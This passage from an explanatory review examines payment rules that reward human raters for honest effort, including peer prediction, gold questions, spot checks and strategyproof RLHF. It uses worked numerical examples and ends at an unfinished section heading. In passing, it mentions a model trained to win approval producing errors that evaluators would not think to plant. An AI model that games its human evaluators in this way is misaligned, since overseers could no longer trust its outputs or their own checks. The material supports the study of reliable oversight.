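
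If both raters always say "correct", they match on A and also match on B and C, so each earns 1 − 1 = 0. If only one rater always says "correct" and the other is honest, they match 62% of the time in both comparisons, so the first rater still earns 0 on average. A rater who tosses a coin also averages 0, however biased the coin. A rater who reverses every verdict averages −0.151.

If the other rater reads everything, a rater who reads a random half of the items and says "correct" to the rest earns about 0.076, half the payment for reading them all. If both raters independently skip half, each earns about 0.038, a quarter of that payment.

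More generally, if the raters are right with probabilities *p* and *p*′, and a share *q* of the answers is correct, the average payment is

2(2*p* − 1)(2*p*′ − 1)*q*(1 − *q*).

The average score of a rater who reads the items increases with the rater's own accuracy, provided that the other rater does better than chance, but it shrinks when nearly all the answers are correct. For raters who are right 80% of the time, it drops from 0.151 at *q* = 0.7 to 0.065 at *q* = 0.9 and 0.007 at *q* = 0.99. Since a rater who doesn't read earns 0 on average, the payment has to cover the full cost of reading. If that cost is ten cents an item, one unit of score must be worth at least 66 cents at *q* = 0.7, $1.54 at *q* = 0.9 and about $14 at *q* = 0.99. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that an evaluator can always choose a large enough multiplier if there is a known limit to how lopsided the batch can be.

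In their model, a rater who makes no effort does no better than a coin toss, and one who makes full effort reaches a level of accuracy that depends on the rater. They prove that full effort with honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays any rater more, even when raters differ in ability. This guarantee is much stronger than that of Miller and colleagues. The evaluator also doesn't need to know the share of correct answers or anyone's error rate, apart from limits that help set the multiplier.

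### Verdicts with more than two grades

Shnayder and colleagues found a shorter proof, which also shows where the rule fails. For each pair of verdicts *i* and *j*, let

Δᵢⱼ = P(*i*, *j*) − P(*i*)P(*j*),

where P(*i*, *j*) is the probability that one rater privately judges an item to be *i* while another judges it to be *j*, and P(*i*)P(*j*) is what that probability would be if their judgements were unrelated. In the running example, Δ is 0.0756 for each of the two matching pairs and −0.0756 for each of the two mismatched pairs. A strategy's average payment is the sum of Δ over all the pairs of private judgements that lead to matching reports. Honest raters match only when their judgements match, so they collect both positive numbers and neither negative one. No strategy can beat that.

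The argument needs all the positive numbers to lie on matching pairs. With grades, that is often false. A rater who thinks an essay deserves 2 out of 5 has reason to expect that another rater will give it 2 or 3. Consider an invented example with three grades, in which the values of Δ are:

| | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poor** | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| **Fair** | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
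| **Good** | −0.08 | −0.05 | 0.13 |

Honest raters earn 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.13 = 0.22. If they agree to report "poor" whenever they think the work is poor or fair, they also collect the two entries of 0.02 and earn 0.26, so the payment rewards them for not distinguishing poor work from fair work.

Shnayder and colleagues checked how common this is, using 325,523 peer assessments of 104 questions from 17 large online courses. Only about a third of the questions with three possible grades met the condition the original rule needs, and none with four or five did. The students were not paid based on one another's marks, so the data show how their marks were related but not how they would respond to the rule.

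Their solution, the correlated agreement mechanism, counts two reports as a match whenever the corresponding Δ is positive. In the example, "poor" and "fair" now count as a match, and honest raters earn 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.13 = 0.26. Merging the two grades earns the same amount. Shnayder and colleagues call the mechanism informed truthful, meaning that no strategy pays more than honesty and any strategy that ignores the work pays strictly less. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) states that honesty is strictly better for a rater whose peers are honest if no two grades have the same pattern of positive and negative Δ entries. The example does not meet this condition because "poor" and "fair" have the same pattern.

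The evaluator has to know which grades tend to go together, but not how strongly. Shnayder and colleagues also give a version that estimates this from reports on many items, with a slightly weaker guarantee.

Kamble and colleagues use a large set of similar items in another way, by paying more for agreement on unpopular verdicts. The simplest such rule pays 1 divided by the verdict's overall frequency. In the batch with 90 correct answers, honest raters say "incorrect" 26% of the time, so a match on "incorrect" pays 1/0.26 = 3.85, while a match on "correct" pays 1/0.74 = 1.35. A rater who has found a mistake has a 38% chance of a match by saying "incorrect" and a 62% chance by saying "correct", so the expected payment is 0.38 × 3.85 = 1.48 for reporting the mistake and 0.62 × 1.35 = 0.83 for hiding it. If everyone says "correct", its frequency rises to 100% and each match pays just 1, less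 than the honest average of 1.17. Kamble and colleagues use a more elaborate measure of popularity, which requires many similar items.

### Paying for answers and predictions

All these multi-item rules fail when there is only one question to ask. The Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, was the first rule to need no prior knowledge of the raters' beliefs, and it works on a single question. Each rater gives an answer and predicts what percentage of raters will choose each possible answer. A rater who chooses answer *k* receives

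ln(*x*ₖ/*g*ₖ) + Σ *x*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ/*x*ⱼ), summed over all answers *j*,

where *x* is the share of raters who actually chose an answer, *g* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that answer, and *y* is the rater's own prediction. The first term pays for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The second is a logarithmic score for the prediction. It is zero if the prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise.

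Prelec and his colleagues' later model of the Philadelphia question illustrates the first term. In the model, the 67% of people who wrongly answer "yes" expect 86% of people to answer "yes", while those who answer "no" expect 71% to. The geometric mean of the predictions is 80.7% for "yes" and 18.0% for "no". The first term is therefore ln(0.667/0.807) = −0.19 for a "yes" answer and ln(0.333/0.180) = 0.62 for a "no" answer.

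People who believe "yes" have no reason to switch, because they don't know they are wrong. They think there is a two-thirds chance that Philadelphia is the capital, in which case "yes" would get more votes than predicted. Averaging over both possibilities, they expect to score 0.01 for answering "yes" and −0.55 for answering "no". People who believe "no" expect 0.32 for answering "no" and −0.14 for answering "yes". Each person expects to do best by giving the answer they believe, because holding an opinion is evidence that the opinion is more common than others think.

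This reasoning requires a common prior, meaning that raters start with the same background beliefs, as the surprisingly popular rule also assumes. If two raters start with different beliefs, one may expect an answer to be surprisingly common for reasons unrelated to their own opinion. The scoring formula also needs a large crowd, so that a single report has almost no effect on its shares and averages. With five raters, changing one answer moves a share by 20 percentage points, and a share can easily be zero, which has no logarithm.

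Under these conditions, honesty is the highest-paying equilibrium. But Dasgupta and Ghosh consider the large crowd impractical for paid evaluation, where each extra report on an item costs money. They note that a later version works with few raters but pays the maximum when everyone gives the same answer regardless of the question. Shnayder and colleagues add that asking for beliefs makes a form cumbersome, and that people are notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities.

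### Paying for information about other reports

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, offer a general explanation of why such rules work. They propose paying raters for the mutual information between their reports, a measure of how much knowing one report helps to predict the other. For two reports *x* and *y*, the standard measure is

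Σ P(*x*, *y*) ln[P(*x*, *y*)/(P(*x*)P(*y*))], summed over all pairs of reports.

If the reports are unrelated, every fraction equals 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the total is 0. In the running example, the total is 0.051. If one rater changes a random half of their "incorrect" verdicts to "correct", the other rater's reports become harder to predict from the altered ones, and the total falls to 0.019. By a basic theorem of information theory, misreporting can lower the total or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, because raters cannot add to what they learned from an item without looking at it again. If payment increases with mutual information, then misreporting cannot increase payment.

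Other measures have the same property, and the multi-item payment uses one of them. This measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between P(*x*, *y*) and P(*x*)P(*y*). With four differences of 0.0756, it equals 4 × 0.0756/2 = 0.151, which is what honest raters earned. Shnayder and colleagues report that Kong and Schoenebeck derive several earlier rules, each from a particular measure. Some of the new rules in the framework also make honesty at least as good as any other strategy, whatever the other raters do. But in general the evaluator has to estimate the measure from reports, and the strongest guarantees hold only as the number of items becomes large.

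These rules pay the same if all raters swap "correct" and "incorrect", because the swap leaves the mutual information unchanged. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that this would happen in practice, because it takes coordination and earns nothing extra. A more practical worry is that raters could also earn money by coordinating on an easily observed signal, such as an answer's length, because the rules measure information about other raters' reports rather than about the truth.

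### Choosing between two outputs

RLHF usually asks raters which of two outputs is better. The multi-item rules do not fit this task, because they assume that the items are interchangeable. Different raters' answers are related when their comparisons share an output. For example, someone who hears that A beat B and B beat C should expect A to beat C.

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, base a payment on that relation. Suppose Ann compares replies A and B, Ben compares C and B, and Cara compares C and A. If Cara prefers A to C and Ben prefers C to B, their reports together rank A above B. If Ben prefers B to C and Cara prefers C to A, their reports rank B above A. Ann receives 2 if her choice agrees with this ranking and −2 if it doesn't. If Ben and Cara both choose C, or both reject it, their reports don't rank A against B, and Ann receives 0.

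The rule assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if raters are more likely than not to prefer A to B, and more likely than not to prefer B to C, then they prefer A to C with a higher probability than either. For example, raters might pick the better reply 70% of the time when the two are adjacent in quality, and 90% of the time when comparing the best of the three with the worst. If all six quality orders are equally likely at the start and Ann prefers A to B, then Ben prefers C to B with probability 58% and Cara prefers C to A with probability 42%. Ann then receives an average of 2 × (0.58 − 0.42) = 0.32 if she reports honestly, and −0.32 if she reports the opposite. If all three raters chose the first reply in each pair as listed here, Ben and Cara would both choose C and Ann would receive nothing.

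Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this assumption, and that no other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more. They do not rule out better-paid equilibria in which raters use different strategies, though these would take complex coordination. Evaluators may also have to collect more comparisons, up to six times as many with the simplest construction, so that every pair belongs to a suitable triangle.

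The method also requires each rater to have the same chance of preferring A to B as any other rater. Chen and colleagues think this is reasonable for judging the quality of language-model outputs but doubtful for polarised subjects such as politics. A rater in the minority may earn more by reporting what the majority would prefer.

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on an existing dataset in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. The main test used 249 women aged 30 to 49. Most had grown up in the same part of Japan, and all had spent more than five minutes on the ranking. The researchers chose this group to avoid large violations of transitivity between people. For each person, they drew 100 random triangles of sushi and raters and averaged the payments. With the real rankings, more than 75% of people would have received a positive payment, compared with only about half if everyone had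 answered at random. A person who answered at random while the others were honest would also have earned less. Further tests with less uniform groups gave similar results.

A related version of the rule pays people for agreeing with a friend and disagreeing with a stranger. Using data from 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, Chen and colleagues calculated what users would earn for reporting whether they listened to Lady Gaga. Truthful reports would have earned an average of 0.37, compared with almost zero for random reports.

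These results show that real preferences have enough structure for the payments to distinguish them from noise. But both datasets concern taste, and nobody was paid under the rule, so nobody had a reason to game it. The tests compared honest reports only with random ones. They did not include a group of raters who always preferred the longer reply, which would produce perfectly transitive reports.

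The rule's theory also takes the raters' judgements as given and leaves out the effort of forming them. Chen and colleagues suggest that it could accommodate a choice between making an effort and making none, but say that intermediate levels would need further assumptions. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) model raters who choose both how hard to work on a comparison and whether to report the result truthfully. They keep the assumptions that developers make when they fit a reward model in RLHF. They define three properties that a good payment rule should have, concerning uninformative equilibria, honest reporting and the incentive to make an effort. They also propose a rule called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they hope to prove has all three properties but have not yet done so.

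### The assumptions behind each rule

Certain assumptions are common to all these rules. Raters try to maximise their average payment and have no other interest in the verdict, unlike a student marking down a rival or an employee rating their own company's model. The rules that compare raters also assume that they do not make secret agreements about particular items. In addition, each rule needs the following:

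| Rule | What raters report | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| Proper scoring rule | A probability | An outcome that eventually becomes known |
| Output agreement | A verdict | Raters who expect their own verdict to be the most common one, and who do not settle on a single answer |
| Miller and colleagues | A verdict | An evaluator who knows the share of correct answers and the raters' error rates; raters who share these beliefs and do not settle on a single answer |
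| Dasgupta and Ghosh | A yes-or-no verdict | Several interchangeable items per rater; raters who do better than chance when they try |
| Correlated agreement (Shnayder and colleagues) | One of several grades | Several interchangeable items per rater; knowledge of which grades tend to go together, or enough items to estimate it |
| Popularity-scaled agreement (Kamble and colleagues) | A verdict | Many similar items; raters who judge alike or, for yes-or-no verdicts, a weaker condition on how they differ |
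| Bayesian truth serum | An answer and a prediction of others' answers | A large crowd with a common prior |
| Bonus-penalty payment (Chen and colleagues) | A choice between two outputs | Strongly transitive preferences; raters who are alike; no reason to favour either output before seeing them |

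## Theory: what peer payments cannot guarantee, and what trusted checks add

The strongest peer payment rules make honest reporting the best-paid equilibrium, but the proofs assume that a rater's only information about an item is the judgement formed by reading it. Real raters can also see at a glance how long an answer is, whether it contains equations and how confident it sounds. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) calls such information a low-quality signal and shows that once raters have it, no rule that relies on reports alone can guarantee that honest effort pays best.

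### Earning more by reporting length

Suppose that, in the batch where 70 of 100 answers are correct and raters who read are right 80% of the time, half the answers are long and length is unrelated to correctness. The raters all say "correct" for long answers and "incorrect" for short ones. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, they always match on the shared item and match half the time on different items, so each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per item. Honest raters earn 0.151 and have to read the answers. Even raters who read everything and never made a mistake would earn only 0.42.

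The rule paid nothing to raters who said "correct" every time, because their verdict never varied. But length varies from item to item, as correctness does, and raters agree about it perfectly. If a share *h* of the answers is long, raters earn 2*h*(1 − *h*) by reporting length instead of correctness. That is more than honest reporting pays when *h* is between about 8% and 92%.

Other rules based on reports have the same weakness. These are the average payments per item in this batch:

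| Rule | Everyone judges honestly | Everyone reports length |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0.151 | 0.50 |
| Popularity-scaled agreement, simplest version | 1.32 | 2.00 |
| Mutual information | 0.051 | 0.69 |

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a rater who starts reading while everyone else goes by length earns nothing, because correctness does not help predict length. If a share *s* of the other raters go by length, a rater can expect 0.5*s* for joining them and 0.151(1 − *s*) for judging honestly. Joining them pays more once *s* passes about 23%, even if reading takes no effort.

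Raters would still have to settle on the same signal, but they may manage this even in a large crowd that cannot communicate. *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), a later summary by the same three researchers, explains how, using the example of students marking essays. The students may not agree on a single feature, but each can form a quick impression from length, spelling and vocabulary together, and these impressions may be similar. Raters of AI answers could do the same without intending to cheat.

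### Why a better formula would not help

The proof starts with any payment rule that works without advance knowledge of how raters' judgements are related, and any pattern of judgements that raters would report honestly under it. It then considers a batch in which careful reading produces that pattern and an easily observed signal produces the same one. The two sets of reports look alike, so the rule pays the same for both. But reporting the signal saves raters the effort of reading, so every rater is better off when they all report it.

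This shows that for every such rule, honesty is not the best-paid equilibrium in at least one batch, though it may be in others. If the careful judgements happen to be closely related and the low-effort signals are not, honest raters may earn enough extra to make up for the effort of reading. But the evaluator cannot be sure of this from the reports.

The theorem also does not cover rules, such as Miller and colleagues', for which the evaluator already knows how careful judgements are related. An evaluator who knows that honest raters disagree on 32% of items could suspect raters who never disagree. But for a new AI model, nobody knows the right rate in advance, and raters could imitate it by judging some items by length and guessing on others.

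In the basic model, the low-effort signal is unrelated to quality and identical for all raters. In the 2020 summary, the signal can, more realistically, be partly related to quality, as when longer answers are somewhat more likely to be correct. Raters still agree more about this signal than about quality, so they can coordinate on it more easily.

Peer payments also have a limit that is unrelated to laziness. In *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, Zheng, Yu and Chen study which kinds of information a multi-item rule can elicit. Like Miller and colleagues' rule, these rules can separate two judgements only if the judgements lead a rater to expect different reports from others. Suppose only one rater can tell a harmless gap in a proof from a fatal one. That rater expects the same reports from the others whichever gap it is, so no peer payment can make it strictly better to report the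 right one. This is a problem for AI evaluation, where the most valuable rater may be the only one who understands the flaw.

One way to handle signals that take little effort to obtain is to ask for them openly. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule by Kong and Schoenebeck that pays careful raters for predicting what hasty raters will say. The rule assumes that people who look closely also know what others see at a glance, much as people who know Pennsylvania's capital also know the common wrong answer. An experiment with human subjects found some evidence for this assumption, but the rule applies only where it holds.

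### Paying only for agreement with trusted checks

An evaluator who can afford some expert verdicts has a simpler option. An expert judges a random sample of the items, and each rater earns a bonus for agreeing with the expert on those items and a flat fee for the rest. Gao and colleagues had already used such a system in a large university class. Because no rater's payment depends on the other raters, reading the items can be the best choice whatever the others do. Economists call this a dominant strategy, and it is a much stronger guarantee than an equilibrium.

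The bonus may have to be large. In the batch with 70 correct answers, an honest rater matches a perfectly accurate expert 80% of the time, and a lazy rater who always says "correct" matches 70% of the time. If the expert checks 10% of the items, reading an answer raises the rater's chance of a bonus on that item by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.7), or one percentage point. The bonus has to be more than 100 times the value of the effort saved by not reading. If that effort is worth ten cents per answer, the bonus must be more than $10, and an honest rater earns more than 80 cents per item on average.

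Checking fewer items saves the expert's time but makes raters' pay depend more on chance. If the expert checks 1% of items, the bonus must exceed $100. The average payment stays the same, but an honest rater who judges 100 items can expect less than one bonus.

A plain bonus for agreeing with the expert fails when most answers are correct. If 90 of the 100 answers are correct, a lazy rater who always says "correct" matches the expert 90% of the time and an honest one only 80%, so no bonus makes reading worthwhile. Gao and colleagues' comparison of payment schemes uses a version that borrows the subtraction from Dasgupta and Ghosh. The rater gains a point for matching the expert on the checked item, and loses a point if the rater's verdict on a second item matches the expert's verdict on an unrelated third item. Always saying "correct" earns nothing on average. An honest rater earns 0.252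 points per checked item in the batch with 70 correct answers and 0.108 in the batch with 90. With 10% of items checked, a point must be worth about 40 times the effort of reading an item in the first batch and 93 times in the second.

All this assumes that the expert's verdict is closer to a careful rater's judgement than to a signal raters can pick up with little effort, such as a confident tone. If the expert also trusts that tone, the checks will reward raters for trusting it.

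### Whether peer payments reduce the need for checks

Gao and colleagues prove that, for a large class of rules, an evaluator needs more checks when using a peer payment for the unchecked items than when paying a flat fee for them.

Suppose that a point is worth a dollar, reading costs five cents an item and the expert is always right. With a flat fee, reading is worthwhile if the check rate times 25.2 cents exceeds five cents, so the expert has to check about 20% of the items. With Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment instead of the flat fee, raters who all report length earn 50 cents on an unchecked item and nothing on a checked one. Honest raters earn 15.1 cents on an unchecked item and 25.2 cents on a checked one, minus five cents for reading in either case. The group earns more by being honest only if the expert checks at least 66% of the items. If everyone else reports length, a single rater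 gains from reading only if the expert checks more than 73%, because a rater who reads gives up the payments for agreeing with the others.

The general result has one main condition. If reading took no effort and the expert checked nothing, some effortless equilibrium would have to pay raters better than honesty. When that condition holds, the flat-fee scheme never needs more checks than the hybrid, however much effort reading actually takes. Gao and colleagues show that it holds for every peer prediction rule they knew of that works without advance knowledge of the raters' judgements, including those of Shnayder and colleagues and Kamble and colleagues. Their proof assumes a low-effort signal that points to each possible verdict equally often and, for rules that also ask raters to predict others' reports, a scoring rule that treats all verdicts alike.

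Xu and colleagues raise three objections to Gao and colleagues' analysis. First, it holds the payment for a checked item fixed, although an evaluator can make up for fewer checks by paying more for each. Second, it adds up payments item by item. Xu and colleagues favour tournaments, which rank raters by total score and pay them by rank, because these can motivate effort more cheaply. Third, the result depends on signals that take little effort to obtain and about which all raters agree.

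In the running example, paying ten times as much for checked items cuts the required check rate to 2% with a flat fee but only to 14% with the hybrid. If there is no easy signal to agree on, and raters who don't read can only guess, the peer payment of 15.1 cents covers the five-cent cost of reading without any checks. So whether peer payments help or hurt in this example depends mostly on whether raters would coordinate on something easy to see, which is an empirical question about behaviour. Xu and colleagues concede that such coordination is a serious worry for AI evaluation, since judging whether a reply sounds authoritative is much easier than judging whether it is true.

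They also propose a common measure for comparing payment rules. A rule's spot-check equivalence is the share of items that a checker who always knows the truth would have to check to do as well as the rule. A value of 1 means the rule is as good as checking everything, and 0 means it is no better than paying at random. "As well" can mean motivating a given level of effort at the same total cost, or producing scores that track the quality of raters' reports equally closely. Xu and colleagues prove that the two meanings give the same answer under certain statistical assumptions. An evaluator can use this figure to compare the cost of extra raters with the cost of an expert.

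In their simulations, 50 raters judged 500 items, with five raters per item. The raters' error rates came from a dataset of Mechanical Turk workers choosing among four answers. When raters made 60% of full effort, correlated agreement and two mutual-information rules performed slightly worse than checking half the items. Output agreement and a popularity-scaled rule performed better than checking 60%. All the peer rules did worse when everyone made little effort, because they compared each rater with peers whose reports were mostly noise. Correlated agreement and the mutual-information rules improved when each rater judged more items, which gave them better estimates of how reports were related.

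Output agreement ranks near the top, which is surprising because it rewards raters for giving the same verdict every time. It does well here because the simulated raters honestly report whatever they observe, and those who make no effort guess at random. None of them always answers "correct" or judges by length. These figures therefore measure how well each rule detects effort among honest raters, but they don't measure how well it withstands coordination.

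### Getting more from each check

The check rate can vary between reports. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) shows how to vary it using the fewest checks when there are two possible grades. In the paper's model, a student earns a reward *R* if the report is checked and matches a teaching assistant's grade, and nothing if it is unchecked. Marking honestly takes effort *c*.

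With a fixed rate, the assistant must check at least (*c*/*R*)/(P(b, b) − P(a, b)) of the reports. Here a is the more common grade and b the rarer one, P(b, b) is the probability that two honest markers both give b, and P(a, b) is the probability that the first gives a and the second gives b. The better scheme uses a different rate for each grade:

- It checks a report of a with probability (*c*/*R*)/(P(b given b) − P(b)).
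- It checks a report of b with probability (*c*/*R*)/(P(a given a) − P(a)).

P(b given b) is the probability that one marker gives b when another has done so.

In one example, 80% of the assignments deserve the common grade, markers are right 90% of the time and the reward is 25 times the cost of effort. The better scheme checks 10% of reports of the common grade and 29% of reports of a rare one. A student who reports a rare grade is less likely to match the assistant, and the more frequent checks make up for this by giving the student more chances to earn the reward. With three students per assignment, the assistant has to mark 18% of the assignments, compared with 50% under the fixed rate. With ten students, the figure rises to 23%.

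The scheme sometimes doesn't use the assistant's mark on an assignment when paying a student who gave it the common grade. Using every available mark would disturb the balance between the two grades and create more work for the assistant. To set the rates, the evaluator also has to know how many assignments deserve each grade and how accurate the markers are. A teacher may know this from earlier years, but the evaluator of a new AI model usually won't.

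Even when the checking rate can vary, the expert's work still grows with the crowd. If the expert has to check a tenth of the raters, a crowd ten times as large needs ten times as many checks. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by arranging raters in layers. The supervisor shares one item with each of, say, five raters, each of those raters shares one item with each of five others, and so on. A rater is penalized for disagreeing with the person directly above on the shared item, without knowing which item that is. With five layers, a supervisor who judges five items can provide incentives for 3,905 raters.

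Raters in the top layer know that an accurate supervisor will check them, so they do best by working carefully. Raters in the next layer can therefore expect careful checking, which gives them the same incentive, and so on down the layers. In this model, every equilibrium is honest if the penalty is high enough. If the supervisor wants errors on no more than 20% of items, the penalty has to be about two thirds larger than if a perfect supervisor checked every rater directly, but it does not have to grow as layers are added.

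However, raters must know which layer they are in. If they don't, and the crowd is more than twice as large as the group the supervisor checks, there is again an equilibrium in which everyone gives the same answer regardless of the item. The chain of reasoning is also demanding for a rater five layers down, who has to trust that everyone above has followed it.

The Deep Bayesian Trust mechanism, which Goel and Faltings published in 2019, also uses a few trusted verdicts to motivate a large crowd. As Zarkoob and colleagues describe it, the evaluator uses items with known answers to motivate a small group of raters, then uses that group's reports on other items to motivate everyone else. Honesty is the best choice as long as each rater uses the same strategy on all items, so the guarantee does not cover a rater who recognises the items with known answers and takes care only over those.

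Both schemes give raters an incentive to be careful without giving them the expert's knowledge. The model of de Alfaro and colleagues assumes that, on average, raters can reach the required accuracy if they try hard enough. That may be true of students marking an assignment they have just done. But if nobody below the supervisor can follow a proof, adding layers only compares one uninformed opinion with another.

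### Gold questions for people who train chatbots

Companies that collect preferences for RLHF can hide gold questions, whose correct answers they prepared beforehand, among the ordinary comparisons. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who receives a base salary plus a bonus for passing a test made up of these questions.

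The company's loss, compared with what it could achieve if it observed effort directly, shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of gold questions. By that formula, going from 25 to 100 questions cuts the loss by a factor of about 2.4. The improvement is this slow because annotators can relax when a test is very reliable, until they are only just above the pass mark, where the result is uncertain again. If their effort were fixed, the chance of a wrong result would fall exponentially with *n*.

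Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, find that a bonus that rises steadily with measured quality does better, because the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Using four times as many questions would cut the loss to a quarter, and no other form of contract can improve on that rate. They also cite reports that more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets are noise.

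Preferences also have no obvious correct answer, since two careful people may prefer different replies. *How Humans Help LLMs* therefore proposes monitoring annotators for self-consistency instead of comparing them with an expert, whose tastes may differ. This can expose annotators who choose at random, but not someone who always picks the longer reply and is therefore perfectly consistent.

The theory behind gold questions suggests that they should have clear answers and look like ordinary items. To find such questions, the golden-questions study selects the comparisons for which a reward model's predictions are most certain. In most of the six datasets tested, the model's prediction matched the human label on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of comparisons.

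The researchers then tested these gold questions with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. They compared the gold questions with the attention checks common in surveys, which contain an instruction such as "Please select the first option". For each type, they separated the annotators who got every question right from those who got at least one wrong, and compared the two groups' accuracy on ordinary items. The gap was larger for the gold questions, so these were better at identifying careful annotators. The test didn't compare different bonuses, so it doesn't measure how much harder people work when a bonus depends on gold questions.

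This way of choosing questions also has a drawback for oversight. If the raters whose choices trained the reward model trusted a confident tone, the model's predictions may be most certain for comparisons in which one reply sounds much more confident. When that reply is wrong, the gold questions would penalise the rare annotator who noticed. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that human experts filter the selected questions, which would help if the experts can see the error.

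### Items that nobody can check

Checks influence how raters treat unchecked items only if raters can't tell which items are checked. This is hard to ensure because, as de Alfaro and colleagues point out, raters can compare notes and find the gold questions by seeing which items they have in common. For example, students might ask each other whether they also graded the app with the ball that goes through a green wall. Using more gold questions, and giving different ones to different people, makes this harder but raises the cost.

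For AI supervision, a worse problem is that difficult items are easy to recognise. Suppose that 20 of 100 items are research-level proofs that no available expert can check, and the other 80 are ordinary questions. Raters quickly learn that nobody checks the proofs, so they read the ordinary questions carefully and approve every proof without reading it. Their accuracy on the checked items is 80%, the same as if they had read everything. A peer payment on the proofs alone would not help much, because raters could coordinate on length, notation and tone.

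An evaluator can create difficult items with known answers by planting mistakes in correct work. De Alfaro and colleagues describe an earlier system that made new gold questions by injecting common errors into items on which reliable workers agreed. However, a model trained to win approval may produce errors that nobody would think to plant, and catching planted errors doesn't show that raters would catch these.

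Another possibility is to delay part of the payment, because some proofs that nobody can check today will later get a formal verification or an expert review. If raters believe that 5% of the proofs will be checked this way, reading can still be worthwhile, but by the earlier calculation the bonus would have to be worth 200 times the effort of reading. For a hard proof, that effort might be days of work. The calculation also assumes that a careful reader can judge the proof with 80% accuracy. If careful reading makes a rater no more accurate than guessing, no bonus can make it worthwhile.

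### Raters who want to change the model

The results so far assume that raters care only about money and effort. But people who train a chatbot may also care how it behaves. Someone who wants shorter replies can choose the shorter reply in every comparison, even when the longer one is more accurate. Gold questions are unlikely to catch this person if they answer the clear cases honestly and misreport only the close ones, where a single vote has more influence anyway. People who vote on public leaderboards to promote a favourite model have a similar motive.

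A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. This depends on how the developer combines the reports. Suppose five raters say how long a typical reply should be, and their honest answers are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 sentences. The average is five, but the rater who wants eight can raise it to eight by claiming to want 23. The median is also five, but that rater can't raise it by exaggerating, because their honest answer is already above it. They can only lower it, by claiming to want fewer than five.

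Standard RLHF is closer to the average. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof, and that even one strategic rater can pull the model arbitrarily far from what serves the group best. The paper proposes estimating a separate reward function for each rater and taking a cautious form of median. Under certain assumptions about the data, this method is approximately strategyproof, and the policy it learns approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

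The same paper proves that, with *k* raters, any strategyproof method can in the worst case produce a policy that is *k* times worse for the group than the best one. To see how such losses arise, suppose Ann and Ben each value policy X at $2 and policy Y at nothing, while Cara values Y at $10 and X at nothing. Policy Y is worth $10 to the group and X only $4. A majority vote is strategyproof but chooses X, because it ignores how strongly people feel. If the developer asked people how strongly they felt, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate.

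Payments can remove that reason. Under a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, the developer chooses the policy with the highest total stated value, and each rater pays the amount by which their participation leaves the others worse off. In the example, the developer chooses Y. Without Cara, Ann and Ben would have had X, worth $4 to them together, so Cara pays $4 for a result she values at $10. Ann could get X by claiming it was worth $9 to her. But Ben and Cara would then have a policy worth $2 to them together instead of one worth $10, so Ann would have to pay $8 for something she values at $2.

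VCG payments protect against one dishonest rater but not against two who cooperate. If Ann and Ben both claim that X is worth $11, the developer chooses X, and would still choose it if either claim were removed. Neither rater alone changes the outcome, so neither pays anything. The scheme also requires raters to put a price on a model's behaviour and perhaps to pay for it, which is a strange thing to ask of someone rating for wages. It seems better suited to a few organisations that train a model together. *How Humans Help LLMs* mentions mechanisms by Sun and colleagues for such a setting, where reward models from several parties are combined.

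The same paper mentions work by Hao and Duan on raters who misreport to sway a model over many rounds, while the developer tries to learn which rater is most accurate. To learn this, the developer needs evidence of accuracy that the raters do not control, such as an outcome or a trusted check. VCG payments cannot supply that evidence, because they make people honest about what they want, not about what is true. Suppose a rater would gain $1,000 if the developer rejected a rival's sound proof. Under VCG, the rater's best strategy is to state that value truthfully, and the developer rejects the proof if nobody else values it as highly.

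## Experiments: how paid raters respond to incentive schemes

The theorems about peer payments assume that raters know the payment rule and work out how to earn the most from it. Real raters may not understand the rule, and those who do may find a way to get paid without reading what they are rating.

In 2011 Shaw, Horton and Chen asked laypeople to judge the quality of content under several incentive schemes. One group was given a description of the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Lehmann (2024) reports in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that this group judged more accurately than a group under a proper scoring rule, a highly significant difference. This is surprising, because a proper scoring rule rewards accuracy directly, while the truth serum only compares people's responses with one another.

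Lehmann argues that experiments of this kind test the effect of a promise rather than the truth serum's formula. Because the formula is hard to explain, researchers usually tell people that honest answers will earn the most and leave out the details. He calls this the intimidation method. It depends on people believing the promise, so it would work just as well with a different formula or no formula at all.

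### A game in which lying paid

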